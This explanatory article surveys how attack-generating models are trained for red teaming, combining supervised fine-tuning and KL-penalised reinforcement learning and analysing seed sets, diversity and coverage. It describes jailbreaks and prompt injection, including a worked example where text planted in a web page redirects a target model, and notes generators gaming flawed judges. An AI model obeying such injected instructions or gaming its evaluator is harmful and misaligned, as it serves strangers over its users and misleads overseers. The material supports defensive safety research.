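# Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning in models that generate red-teaming inputs

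## Models that generate test inputs, and the two ways of training them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults before anyone else does. Companies that build language models pay people to do this, and now also train language models to do it. Such a model, called the generator, writes inputs intended to make a second model misbehave. Developers often train it in two stages. They start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the generator to imitate inputs that have already worked. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the generator tries inputs of its own and an algorithm steers it towards the ones that succeed.

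*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines red teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. In one well-known failure, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites Microsoft's explanation that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

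Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that human testing is costly and slow. Even a large collection of human attacks can also reflect the habits of a small group. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, but about 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red* that a model trained to resist a fixed collection quickly overfits to the attack patterns in it and stays open to an attacker who adapts. Their generator, built at OpenAI, found more working attacks than human red-teamers had on scenarios from a 2025 contest, though they add that people may still find classes of attack it would not produce.

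### Generator, target and judge

Automated red teaming runs in a loop. A generator writes a test input, the target (the system under test) responds, and a judge scores the response. Papers also call the generator the attacker, the red LM or the red-team model, and some call the target the victim or the defender.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave their generator goals that included a harmless one, making the target urge daily exercise. Suppose a user asks the target about train times and the target consults a web page. The generator receives the goal and writes a passage, which a program inserts into the page. The target reads the altered page and answers the user. The judge, another language model, receives the answer and the yes-or-no question of whether it urges daily exercise.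 The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes".

If the answer contains only train times, the score is close to zero and the test has found no failure. If it also recommends a run before breakfast, the score is close to one and the generator has found a failure. The advice is harmless, but the target followed an instruction from a stranger's web page, and another passage might exploit the same weakness to obtain the user's private data.

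The reason to train a generator is that an ordinary language model does poorly when it is only prompted to write test inputs. In experiments by Beutel and colleagues, a model that followed instructions well but had no training as an attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, even when given an example.

Judges range from short programs to language models. Perez and colleagues mention a short program that checks whether a reply contains a social security number, and they trained a classifier to detect offensive language. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes using a language model as the judge and customising it to any goal written in plain language.

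These judges all make mistakes. The classifier that Perez and colleagues trained labelled 84.5% of utterances correctly, but it rated the generator's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the target's replies. Human adversaries had always spoken first in its training data, so it became biased towards rating odd-numbered turns as offensive. Putting a "Hello" before each question removed the effect. Such flaws matter more during RL, because the generator's reward comes from the judge. Beutel and colleagues warn that a generator can look successful by finding a weakness in the judge, even when the target has done nothing wrong.

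### Three kinds of test input

Early generators wrote questions that drew offensive replies, though the questions themselves could be harmless. One generator in Perez and colleagues' work asked a chatbot what its dream life looked like, and the chatbot answered that if it told, it would have to kill the questioner.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get the target to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. The test input disguises the request by rewording it, presenting it as fiction or approaching it indirectly.

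A prompt injection gives the target an instruction that conflicts with what its developer or user wants. Wallace and colleagues distinguish two forms. In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the instruction sits in third-party material, such as an e-mail, a web page or the output of a software tool, as in the exercise example. The instruction itself can be harmless, since the fault lies in obeying someone who had no authority to give it. NIST, the United States standards institute, also lists direct injection, indirect injection and misuse as separate classes in its taxonomy of attacks, which the OECD summarises in its database of AI policies.

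These differences affect the judge, and therefore what a success means. One general classifier can score offensive replies or jailbreaks across thousands of tests. Beutel and colleagues found no such general judge for indirect injections, because a reply that is right for one user's request may be a failure for another's. For example, an answer in French is a fault only if the user did not want French. Each test therefore needs its own criterion, but that criterion is often clear enough for a program to check, such as whether the target gave away a PIN. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues used rubrics that grade how close a reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. Success rates for injections and jailbreaks are therefore not on the same scale.

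### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Write π(x) for the probability that the generator produces the test input x. Developers collect N inputs that have already made some system fail, or demonstrations of such inputs, and call them x₁ to x_N. This collection is the seed set. SFT adjusts the generator so as to lower the loss

L = −(1/N) · [log π(x₁) + log π(x₂) + … + log π(x_N)]

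which is minus the average log-probability of the seed examples. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive, and the loss falls towards zero as the seeds become more probable. A seed with probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a seed with probability 1/100 adds 4.6, so the training pushes hardest on the seeds that the generator was least likely to write. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of a whole input is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In practice, then, SFT is practice at predicting the next token of each known failure.

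The target and the judge do not appear in this formula. They may have helped to select the seeds, but SFT does not test the generator's outputs. It therefore does not reward the generator for a new kind of input that would defeat the target, or penalize it for a near-copy of a seed that has stopped working.

### Reinforcement learning

In RL the generator writes its own inputs and the target answers them. Hong and colleagues give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

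J = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the target's response to the input x, and R(y) is the reward, typically the judge's score for that response. E is the expected value, the average over the inputs the generator writes and the target's responses to them. The reward can also include other terms, such as the penalty for lack of diversity in *TriPlay-RL* (2026).

The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of an earlier model, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π(x) − log π_ref(x) over inputs that the generator writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the generator is 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain input, that input contributes log 100, or about 4.6, each time it comes up. The developer picks the positive weight β, which sets how large the penalty is for a given distance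 from the reference model.

Developers include the penalty for two reasons. Hong and colleagues use it to keep the inputs close to natural language, since a generator trained on reward alone may drift into gibberish. Perez and colleagues used it to prevent mode collapse, in which the generator settles on a single input with a high reward. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't favour variety, so a generator that repeats one high-reward input scores as well as one that produces many different inputs with the same reward.

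Some algebra gives the distribution that would maximise J:

π_best(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the average reward that input x earns and ∝ means "in proportion to". With β at 0.1, an input that always earns a reward of 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over one that always earns 0. Two inputs that work equally well, however, keep the odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model was a thousand times as likely to write the first as the second, so is the ideal generator. Real training does not reach this ideal, but the formula makes plain how much depends on the choice of reference model.

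*PISmith* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, splits the KL penalty differently, into two parts. One favours varied outputs, which helps the generator find rare weaknesses. The other keeps the generator close to what the reference model would write. *PISmith* objects to this second part because its reference model, a general-purpose language model, encodes no knowledge of effective attacks, so staying close to it holds the generator back where red teaming requires it to move away.

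RL also has a cold-start problem, because it can only improve a generator that already succeeds some of the time. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used procedure in which the generator writes a group of K inputs for the same task and the algorithm compares their rewards. If all K fail, or all K succeed, the rewards are identical and the generator learns nothing from them. When each input has probability s of succeeding, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. For groups of eight, this chance is 83% if one input in five succeeds and 0.8% if one in a thousand does. If the success probability is zero, the generator never improves.

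### The two-stage recipe

To avoid a cold start, a developer can gather a seed set of known failures, use SFT to train the generator on it, and begin RL from the fine-tuned model. This is called a warm start. The fine-tuned model often also serves as the reference model in the KL penalty. Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described this method in 2022.

The known failures used as seeds help the generator start, but they may also limit it to the kinds of weakness people have already found. Suppose that every seed is role-play. After SFT the generator writes mostly role-play, and RL can learn only from inputs that the generator writes. If role-play works on the target, the reward strengthens it, and the samples may never expose an unrelated weakness. If the reference model is made from the same seeds, training also penalizes the generator for moving away from role-play. The objection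 in *PISmith* then takes a different form, because this reference model has been trained on attacks, but only on known ones.

However, the reward depends on the target's response and not on similarity to the seeds, so RL can move the generator away from them once other inputs earn a higher reward. A broad seed set might even lead the generator to try styles that an untrained model would hardly ever produce. Which effect is stronger depends on how varied the seeds are, how strong the penalty is and how long the training runs. The algebra does not settle this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

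### Success, diversity and coverage

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the target fails. The two measures can differ widely. Yin and colleagues trained a generator against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, and tested it on a benchmark of 560 cases. Single attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time (ASR@1), while at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 45.0% of cases (ASR@10). If every attempt had the same independent 18.3% chance of success, at least one of ten would have succeeded in about 87% of cases, so the successes are evidently concentrated in certain cases. Any success rate also depends on the threshold the judge uses to count a success, which is why Hong and colleagues report theirs at a range of thresholds.

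Diversity is how much the generated inputs differ from one another. Four measures are common, the first two of which count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words:

- Self-BLEU scores how far the n-grams of each output overlap with those of the other outputs, so a lower score means more variety.
- The share of unique n-grams is the percentage of all the n-grams in the outputs that are distinct.
- Mean embedding distance converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and averages how far apart these lie.
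- A cluster count sorts the embeddings into groups of similar outputs and counts how many groups the generator reaches.

Each way of measuring diversity has weaknesses, and Beutel and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a metric. Diversity is also not very informative unless it is considered together with success rate. Beutel and colleagues' untrained generator, which succeeded in 2% of attempts, produced more diverse injections than any of the generators they trained. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring diversity only among the inputs that worked.

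Coverage, unlike diversity, measures how many of the target's distinct kinds of failure the inputs reach. A hundred questions on a hundred topics are diverse, but if they all exploit the same weakness, they cover only one kind of failure. Hong and colleagues found that making outputs more random raised coverage only a little, since a handful of very dissimilar inputs can score well on diversity and still miss most of what would work. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage more directly. It uses a grid with 14 categories of harm along one side and styles of attack, such as slang or role-play, along the other, and counts the cells that the generator fills. The grid includes only the categories its designers thought of. Measuring true coverage would require a complete list of the target's failures, but developers use the generator because they don't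 have one.

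## How each training stage changes what the generator produces

The 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues is still worth reading closely because the team tested prompting, SFT and RL with the same generator against the same target, and measured both success and variety each time. The experiment is old for this field, though. Its target was a chatbot far weaker than current systems, and the comparison of training methods covered only offensive replies.

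### The 2022 experiment

The target was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, prompted with a script in which a polite assistant answers a user. This setup is called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. The generator was Gopher without the script. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned to recognise offensive remarks.

The team first prompted the generator to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled until they had 500,000 distinct questions. The prompt did not mention offence, and most of the questions were ordinary small talk, but 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. These questions, all written by the generator, became the seed set.

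They then tried three ways of using what they had found:

- Few-shot prompting put five of the earlier questions into the prompt as examples and left the generator's weights alone. The team drew the examples at random, with odds proportional to exp(score/0.1), where the score is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with a score of 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to serve as an example as a question with a score of 0.
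- SFT trained the generator on 90% of the failures, about 16,600 questions, and kept the rest for validation. The generator saw each question once, because the team wanted to preserve diversity and avoid overfitting.
- RL started from the fine-tuned generator and penalised it for moving away from that same model. The loss gave a weight α to the KL penalty and 1 − α to the reward. The team ran it with α at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, and a lower α means a weaker penalty.

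The comparison used 2,598 questions from each method, to match the number of opening questions in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Paid human adversaries wrote those opening questions, which served as the human baseline.

| Method | Offensive replies (%) | Offensive questions (%) | Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | Unique 3-grams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
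| Few-shot prompting | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| SFT | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 19.5 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| RL, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

### Where the variety went

The share of unique 3-grams fell by 47.2 percentage points between plain prompting and RL at α = 0.3. SFT accounts for 8.9 of those points and RL for the other 38.3.

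RL reduced diversity much less when the penalty was stronger. At α = 0.4, it raised the success rate from 8.7% to 13.9% and lowered the share of unique 3-grams by only 1.1 points. Weakening the penalty from α = 0.4 to 0.35 doubled the success rate but cut the share of unique 3-grams almost in half.

At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Since 42.3% of the questions succeeded and only 22% lacked the word, at least 48% of the successful questions must have contained it. RL was repeating a kind of failure already in the seed set. When Perez and colleagues clustered the original 18,444 failures, one cluster held questions about acting without consequences, including becoming invisible.

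The drop in diversity during SFT is harder to interpret because the diversity figures cover every question a method produced, including those that drew a harmless reply. A generator that stops producing small talk will lose many 3-grams even if it still elicits all the same failures. The paper doesn't report how many distinct kinds of failure each method found, so the table doesn't show whether SFT reduced coverage.

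Few-shot prompting succeeded nearly as often as SFT (7.7% against 8.7%) and kept more of the variety. With 2,598 questions per method, the difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it is not much larger than chance would produce. The team also tried few-shot prompting with a 7-billion-parameter generator. Its success rate rose from 4.3% with plain prompting to 13.4% as they favoured high-scoring examples more strongly, while the share of unique 3-grams stayed at about 79%. The large generator reached about the same success rate after SFT and RL at α = 0.4.

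The share of the small generator's questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, a drawback the diversity figures don't show. Such questions reveal less about how the chatbot treats polite users. Anyone considering SFT without RL afterward would want to compare it with few-shot prompting first.

All three RL runs started from the fine-tuned generator and used it as the reference model, so the experiment shows what RL adds after SFT but not how much SFT helps RL. RL could probably have started from the prompted generator instead, since it already succeeded 3.7% of the time. Such a run might have been slower or settled on a pattern other than invisibility. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the starting model from that of the penalty's reference model, which a developer can choose independently.

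### SFT copies the proportions of the seed set

Write q(x) for the share of the seed set that consists of input x. The SFT loss from the previous section can then be split into two parts:

L = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

H(q) is the entropy of the seed set, which measures how varied the seeds are. Training can't change it. The second part is zero only when the generator's probabilities match the seed shares exactly, so the loss is lowest when they match.

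If three quarters of the seeds are role-play and one quarter are requests in slang, the part of the loss that comes from choosing a family is 0.56 when the generator writes them in the same 75:25 ratio. It is 0.69 when the generator writes them equally often and 1.11 when it reverses the ratio. The loss doesn't depend on which family works better on the target, so if role-play dominates the seeds only because it was easier to collect, SFT will still reproduce that imbalance. A family that is missing from the seeds doesn't appear in the loss, but it becomes less likely because SFT raises the probability of the families in the seeds and all the probabilities must add up to one.

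In the 2022 experiment this effect was probably mild, because the seeds were the generator's own failures. A kind of failure that made up 0.1% of the prompted questions would have appeared about 500 times in 500,000, so SFT would have trained on it. Only very rare kinds were likely to be missed, such as one that occurs once in a million questions, which had a 61% chance of not appearing. Seeds from people or another model may miss kinds of failure that the generator produces often.

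After SFT, the generator was also still far from just copying the seeds. If every seed reliably drew an offensive reply, a mix of 5% seeds and 95% pre-SFT output would be enough to explain the rise in offensive replies from 3.7% to 8.7%. The real share of seed-like questions was probably higher, because the chatbot's replies varied and a question that drew an offensive reply once might not do so again.

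Longer training can have much stronger effects. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions to maths problems for ten passes through the data. They tracked pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which is the counterpart of ASR@k in red teaming. Pass@1 kept improving as training went on, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. In 100 sampled solutions to each test problem, later versions of the model mostly used a single line of reasoning.

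Pass@k can fall even as accuracy rises, because it also depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If it always solves one and never solves the other, both are 50%, because repeating a fixed wrong answer doesn't help. Dang and colleagues found their models moving towards the second case. Their results support the 2022 decision to stop after one pass, but they come from mathematics, where a problem has one right answer, so they don't establish how many passes through a set of attacks are too many.

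### Penalised RL reweights the reference model

The previous section gave the distribution that would maximise the RL objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation, which is short. The task is to choose the probabilities π(x) so as to maximise

Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · log[π(x)/π_ref(x)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(x) must be zero:

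r(x) − β · (log[π(x)/π_ref(x)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that enforces the constraint. Solving for log π(x) gives log π_ref(x) + r(x)/β plus a constant that is the same for every input. Taking exponentials then gives

π_best(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the total equal one.

For any two inputs, Z cancels:

π_best(x₁)/π_best(x₂) = [π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂)] · exp([r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β)

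When two inputs earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 for any β. Weakening the penalty therefore takes probability away from inputs that fail but does not change the odds between inputs that succeed equally. When the reference is an SFT model, the seed set largely determines those odds.

This describes the best possible solution, which a training algorithm might not find. Dang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm that makes a choice more probable after it earns a reward, does find it in a simplified setting. The model chooses from a fixed set of options, where several earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0. With a KL penalty towards the starting model, REINFORCE settles on a distribution in which the good options keep their original ratios.

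A separate proof shows that in the same setting without the KL penalty, REINFORCE and GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of samples, instead end up with a single good option with probability 1. Chance determines which one. An option sampled more often early on gains probability, so it is sampled even more often and eventually displaces others that are just as good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to maximising average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts it. A developer who relies on the penalty has to tune it carefully.

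### An example with one undiscovered failure

Suppose a base model, meaning the generator before any fine-tuning on attacks, writes inputs of which 3% belong to family A, 0.9% to family B and 0.1% to family C. Inputs from these three families always make the target fail, and the other 96% are harmless. People have discovered A and B but not C, and their seed set is 75% A and 25% B.

If we model SFT as an equal mixture of the base model and the seeds, family A's share is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 75% = 39%, and B's is 12.95%. C's share halves to 0.05% because the seeds don't include it.

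The RL stage then gives a reward of 1 for any failure and 0 for a harmless input, with β = 0.2. The formula multiplies the weight of every failure by exp(1/0.2), about 148, and leaves the weights of harmless inputs unchanged. Dividing each weight by the total gives the final shares.

| Share of inputs (%) | Base model | After SFT | After RL, SFT model as reference | After RL, base model as reference |
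|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (known) | 3 | 39 | 74.5 | 64.6 |
| B (known) | 0.9 | 12.95 | 24.7 | 19.4 |
| C (undiscovered) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| Harmless | 96 | 48 | 0.6 | 13.9 |
| Total success | 4 | 52 | 99.4 | 86.1 |

With the SFT model as reference, the generator succeeds almost every time, but only about one in 1,050 of its inputs comes from family C. The rate for the untrained base model is one in 1,000, so the two training stages have made the developer no more likely to discover C. With the base model as reference, the rate is about one in 46.

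Within the formula, the higher success rate does not justify SFT, because a developer can also reach 99.4% by keeping the base model as the reference and lowering β from 0.2 to about 0.12. C then makes up 2.5% of the inputs. SFT does make the solution easier to reach. At the start of RL, the base model succeeds in 4% of attempts, so only 28% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. After SFT, 99% of groups contain both.

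These numbers depend heavily on how far SFT shifts the model toward the seeds. If the fine-tuned model is 95% base model and only 5% seeds, C ends at 1.0%, and total success is 93.5%. Replacing one seed in a hundred with an example of C helps about as much. With the original half-and-half mixture, it raises C's final share to 1.05%, eleven times as high as before. If C appears among the seeds in the same proportion as among the base model's own failures, as was roughly the case for Perez and colleagues, the recipe doesn't disadvantage it at all.

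As a compromise not shown in the table, a developer can start RL from the SFT model, which makes the first successes easy to find, but compute the KL penalty against the base model. In theory this gives the same result as skipping SFT, because the ideal solution depends on the reference model and not on the starting point. The starting point still matters in practice, because the generator has to write an input before it can learn from it.

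### Where the formula stops applying

The formula assumes that training accounts for every possible input, but training uses only a limited number of samples. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 inputs before RL has changed it much. Starting from the base model in the example, it would produce one input from family C on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. Starting from the SFT model, the chance of producing none is 61%. If C never comes up, it earns no reward and becomes even rarer as A and B grow. A rare family can therefore disappear even when the reference model would have preserved it.

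A neural network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case for rewards that are either 0 or 1. When the penalty is weak, the objective favors success far more than closeness to the reference model. If the network can't reach the broad ideal solution, the best one within reach may be concentrated on a single successful output. This is a qualitative prediction, but it implies that a small penalty weight β can lead to mode collapse even though the formula for the ideal distribution doesn't predict it. Leaving out SFT doesn't remove the risk. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports single runs in which generators that started untrained, with a KL weight of just 0.005, still lost much of their variety.

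Rewards are rarely equal, which can help or hurt an undiscovered family. Starting from the SFT model in the example, if A and B work only half the time and C always works, C ends up as 1.1% of the inputs at β = 0.2 and 12.4% at β = 0.1. A strong enough unknown failure can therefore overcome its low starting probability, provided the generator samples it at all. With the base model as reference, however, C would reach 76.5% at β = 0.1, so fine-tuning on the seeds still reduces its share.

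Maximizing reward can also eliminate variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that if one output has the highest reward, even by a tiny margin, the ideal distribution puts all probability on that output as β approaches zero.

This probably contributed to the large number of questions about invisibility in 2022. The reward there was −log(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. The reward was 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.99, which strongly favoured questions that drew flagrant replies. The weights in that experiment correspond roughly to β = α/(1 − α). On that basis, the likelihood of a question with p = 0.99 relative to one with p = 0.5 rose by a factor of about 350 when α was 0.4, and about 9,200 when α was 0.3. The correspondence isn't exact, because the team's training code rescaled some quantities, but it suggests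 why a modest change in α had such a large effect.

Finally, the example treats A, B and C as independent, but the same network generates all three families. Training on role-play and slang might also teach the generator to write fluent requests in general, or to stop refusing to write attacks, and either could make C more likely. Suppose this spillover raised C from 0.1% to 1% during SFT. C would then end at 1.9% after RL, close to the 2.15% it reaches when the base model is the reference. Spillover could just as easily make C less likely if C's style is unlike that of the seeds. No formula predicts which will happen, and the effect may differ between seed sets.

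### Evidence from reasoning models

The formula raises the more general question of whether RL can ever teach a model to produce something its starting model would not. Most of the direct evidence comes from models that solve mathematics and programming problems, where researchers compare pass@k before and after RL. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should catch up once it has enough attempts.

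Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several families of models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

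The starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. For two competition problems, the team also measured the probability the starting model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that it was already likely to produce them. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one test set. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23.

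In mathematics, these models started RL without any SFT. The pattern was the same in programming and in problems with images, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, which is closer to a warm start.

SFT on a stronger model's solutions had the opposite effect. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had been fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and it scored well above its own starting model at every number of attempts. This is an argument for the supervised stage in red teaming. If the seeds contain methods that the base model would hardly ever write, SFT can teach them to the generator, whereas RL might never sample them. Seeds drawn from the generator's own output, as in 2022, can't add such methods.

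Other results limit how far one can generalise. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) is a useful check because it compares two model sizes on more than one kind of problem.

On a set of competition maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter version lost its lead over its starting model as the number of attempts increased, which is what Yue and colleagues would predict. The 32-billion-parameter version stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts. On a logic puzzle that models had probably seen less of before RL, both versions solved problems that their starting models did not. According to the paper, pass@k is also sensitive to sampling settings.

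Models that use tools provide stronger counter-evidence. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the RL-trained model's lead over its starting model grew with the number of attempts. The paper's explanation still involves reweighting. RL favoured the existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, and most of the improvement came from how the model used the information it retrieved.

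These two findings are compatible when a task has several steps. Suppose a task requires five successful steps and the starting model gets each right 10% of the time. It completes the sequence once in 100,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the model completes the sequence 7.8% of the time. The starting model could already perform each step, but for practical purposes the complete solution is new. Something similar applies to generators that attack over a long conversation and, to a lesser degree, to those that write long prompt injections. Short questions like those of 2022 have fewer steps to combine.

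The reasoning studies also test the KL penalty, with mixed results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six penalty strengths on a small model, using the starting model as reference. On one task, the starting model scored 0.91 for diversity, and the model trained with the strongest penalty (β = 0.3) scored 0.931 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On a maths task, the model trained with the same penalty scored only 0.099 for diversity and solved 20.7% of problems, while a rival method that kept rehearsing solutions found earlier in training solved 81.6%. A penalty can only preserve variety that the reference model already has, and it may keep the model from learning the task.

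Yue and colleagues found that adding a very weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower than with no penalty. The reweighting formula does not predict this result.

The starting point for RL also mattered. Dang and colleagues ran RL from different SFT checkpoints and found that the final one improved slowly because it had lost too much variety. An earlier checkpoint did better. The best starting point was a model whose weights were the average of an early and a late checkpoint, a method known as WiSE-FT. Its accuracy matched or beat that of the late checkpoint, and it kept the variety of the early one. A developer of red-teaming generators could test this with almost no extra effort, using checkpoints that SFT already produces.

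Pass@k is an incomplete guide to red teaming because it ignores how many different methods succeed. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which suits mathematics, where a second method of reaching the same answer has little value. In red teaming, a second successful method exposes a separate weakness that someone has to fix. A generator could therefore keep a perfect ASR@k on every scenario after losing most of the ways it once had of making the target fail.

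## Which known failures are used, and what the generator learns from them

In the previous section's worked example, the generator neglected family C because the seed set contained no examples of it. Real seed sets also have gaps, which depend on who wrote the attacks and which system they were attacking. Developers draw seeds from four main sources: failures mined from the target, public lists of harmful requests, archives of human attacks, and demonstrations from a stronger model.

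### Where the seeds come from

The 2022 experiment used 18,444 mined failures as seeds, all from the generator itself. Seeds like these fit the target closely, but they contain only what the generator was already likely to write. They also overrepresent the weaknesses that are easiest to trigger. A weakness that 2% of inputs trigger contributes a hundred times as many seeds as one that 0.02% trigger, even if the rarer one is more serious. When the judge mistakenly flags a harmless reply, the question that prompted it also joins the seed set.

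Public lists of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, take little effort to collect. Researchers also use AdvBench as a test set. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on AdvBench and a second list, Safety-Dataset, then had it write 1,024 attacks on a target of the same size. Only 0.23% of the attacks succeeded, or two or three in total, compared with 2.54% for few-shot prompting.

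The likely reason is that most requests in these lists are stated outright, and a safety-trained target refuses them. A generator that imitates such a list learns what to ask for but not how to get the target to comply. The lists can also be repetitive. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) dropped 203 of AdvBench's 520 requests while screening for quality and duplicates.

Archives of human attacks contain more tactics. In Anthropic's archive of 38,961 attacks, Ganguli and colleagues found small clusters that surprised them, including subtle attempts to draw out misinformation. But the crowdworkers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful, so most of the archive does not consist of known failures. Filtering for successes is also hard because raters disagree about which attacks succeeded. Reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks. With ratings reduced to yes or no, their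 agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two developers who each filtered the archive for successes could end up with quite different seed sets.

The archive is also uneven. Anthropic paid many of the workers per set of conversations, and some saved time by reusing a single fill-in-the-blank template that asked for insults. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics in the re-rated sample, while self-harm and terrorism were much rarer. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic's own staff had found that role-play worked on one of the models, but the archive doesn't include those attacks.

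About 70% of the attacks targeted models that had either no safeguard or only a prompt with example conversations, and 17,739 targeted a single model. Many of these attacks never had to get past safety training, so they may be poor examples for a generator that faces a modern target.

A stronger model can also write the seeds, often with a passage of reasoning before each attack. As the results from mathematics suggested, these seeds may well include tactics that the generator would not have produced. But they also reflect the stronger model's habits and refusals. Suppose a developer requests equal numbers of attacks about weapons and fraud, and the stronger model refuses 60% of the weapons requests but only 10% of the fraud requests. The seed set will then be about 31% weapons attacks and 69% fraud attacks.

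### Format, willingness, topics and tactics

A seed set teaches several things at once. Suppose each seed x is a genuine attack in the required format (a), on some topic (t), using some tactic (k), in particular words (w). The probability of the whole input is a product of probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(x) = log π(a) + log π(t | a) + log π(k | a, t) + log π(w | a, t, k)

The bar means "given". SFT raises the average of this sum over the seeds. The term π(a) covers both format and willingness, because a generator can fail to produce an attack by garbling the layout or by refusing to write one.

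Every seed shows the same format and the same willingness to write attacks, so a hundred seeds give a hundred examples of each. Teaching them also reduces variety only a little, because π(a), the probability that an output is a proper attack, is a factor in the probability of every attack and doesn't affect their relative odds. Suppose a generator refuses or produces garbled text 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% of its outputs divide among three families of attacks in the ratio 30:9:1. If training changes only π(a), from 10% to 100%, each family becomes ten times as common and the ratio stays the same. RL also gets easier, because more groups of samples contain both a success and a failure. If 4% of proper attacks succeed, the share of groups of eight that contain both rises from 3% to 28%.

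Topics and tactics vary from seed to seed, and SFT trains the generator to reproduce them in the same proportions. Small seed sets can miss the rare ones. If a tactic accounts for 1% of working attacks, 100 randomly chosen seeds have a 37% chance of missing it. For a tactic that accounts for 0.1%, the chance is 90% with 100 seeds and still 14% with 2,000.

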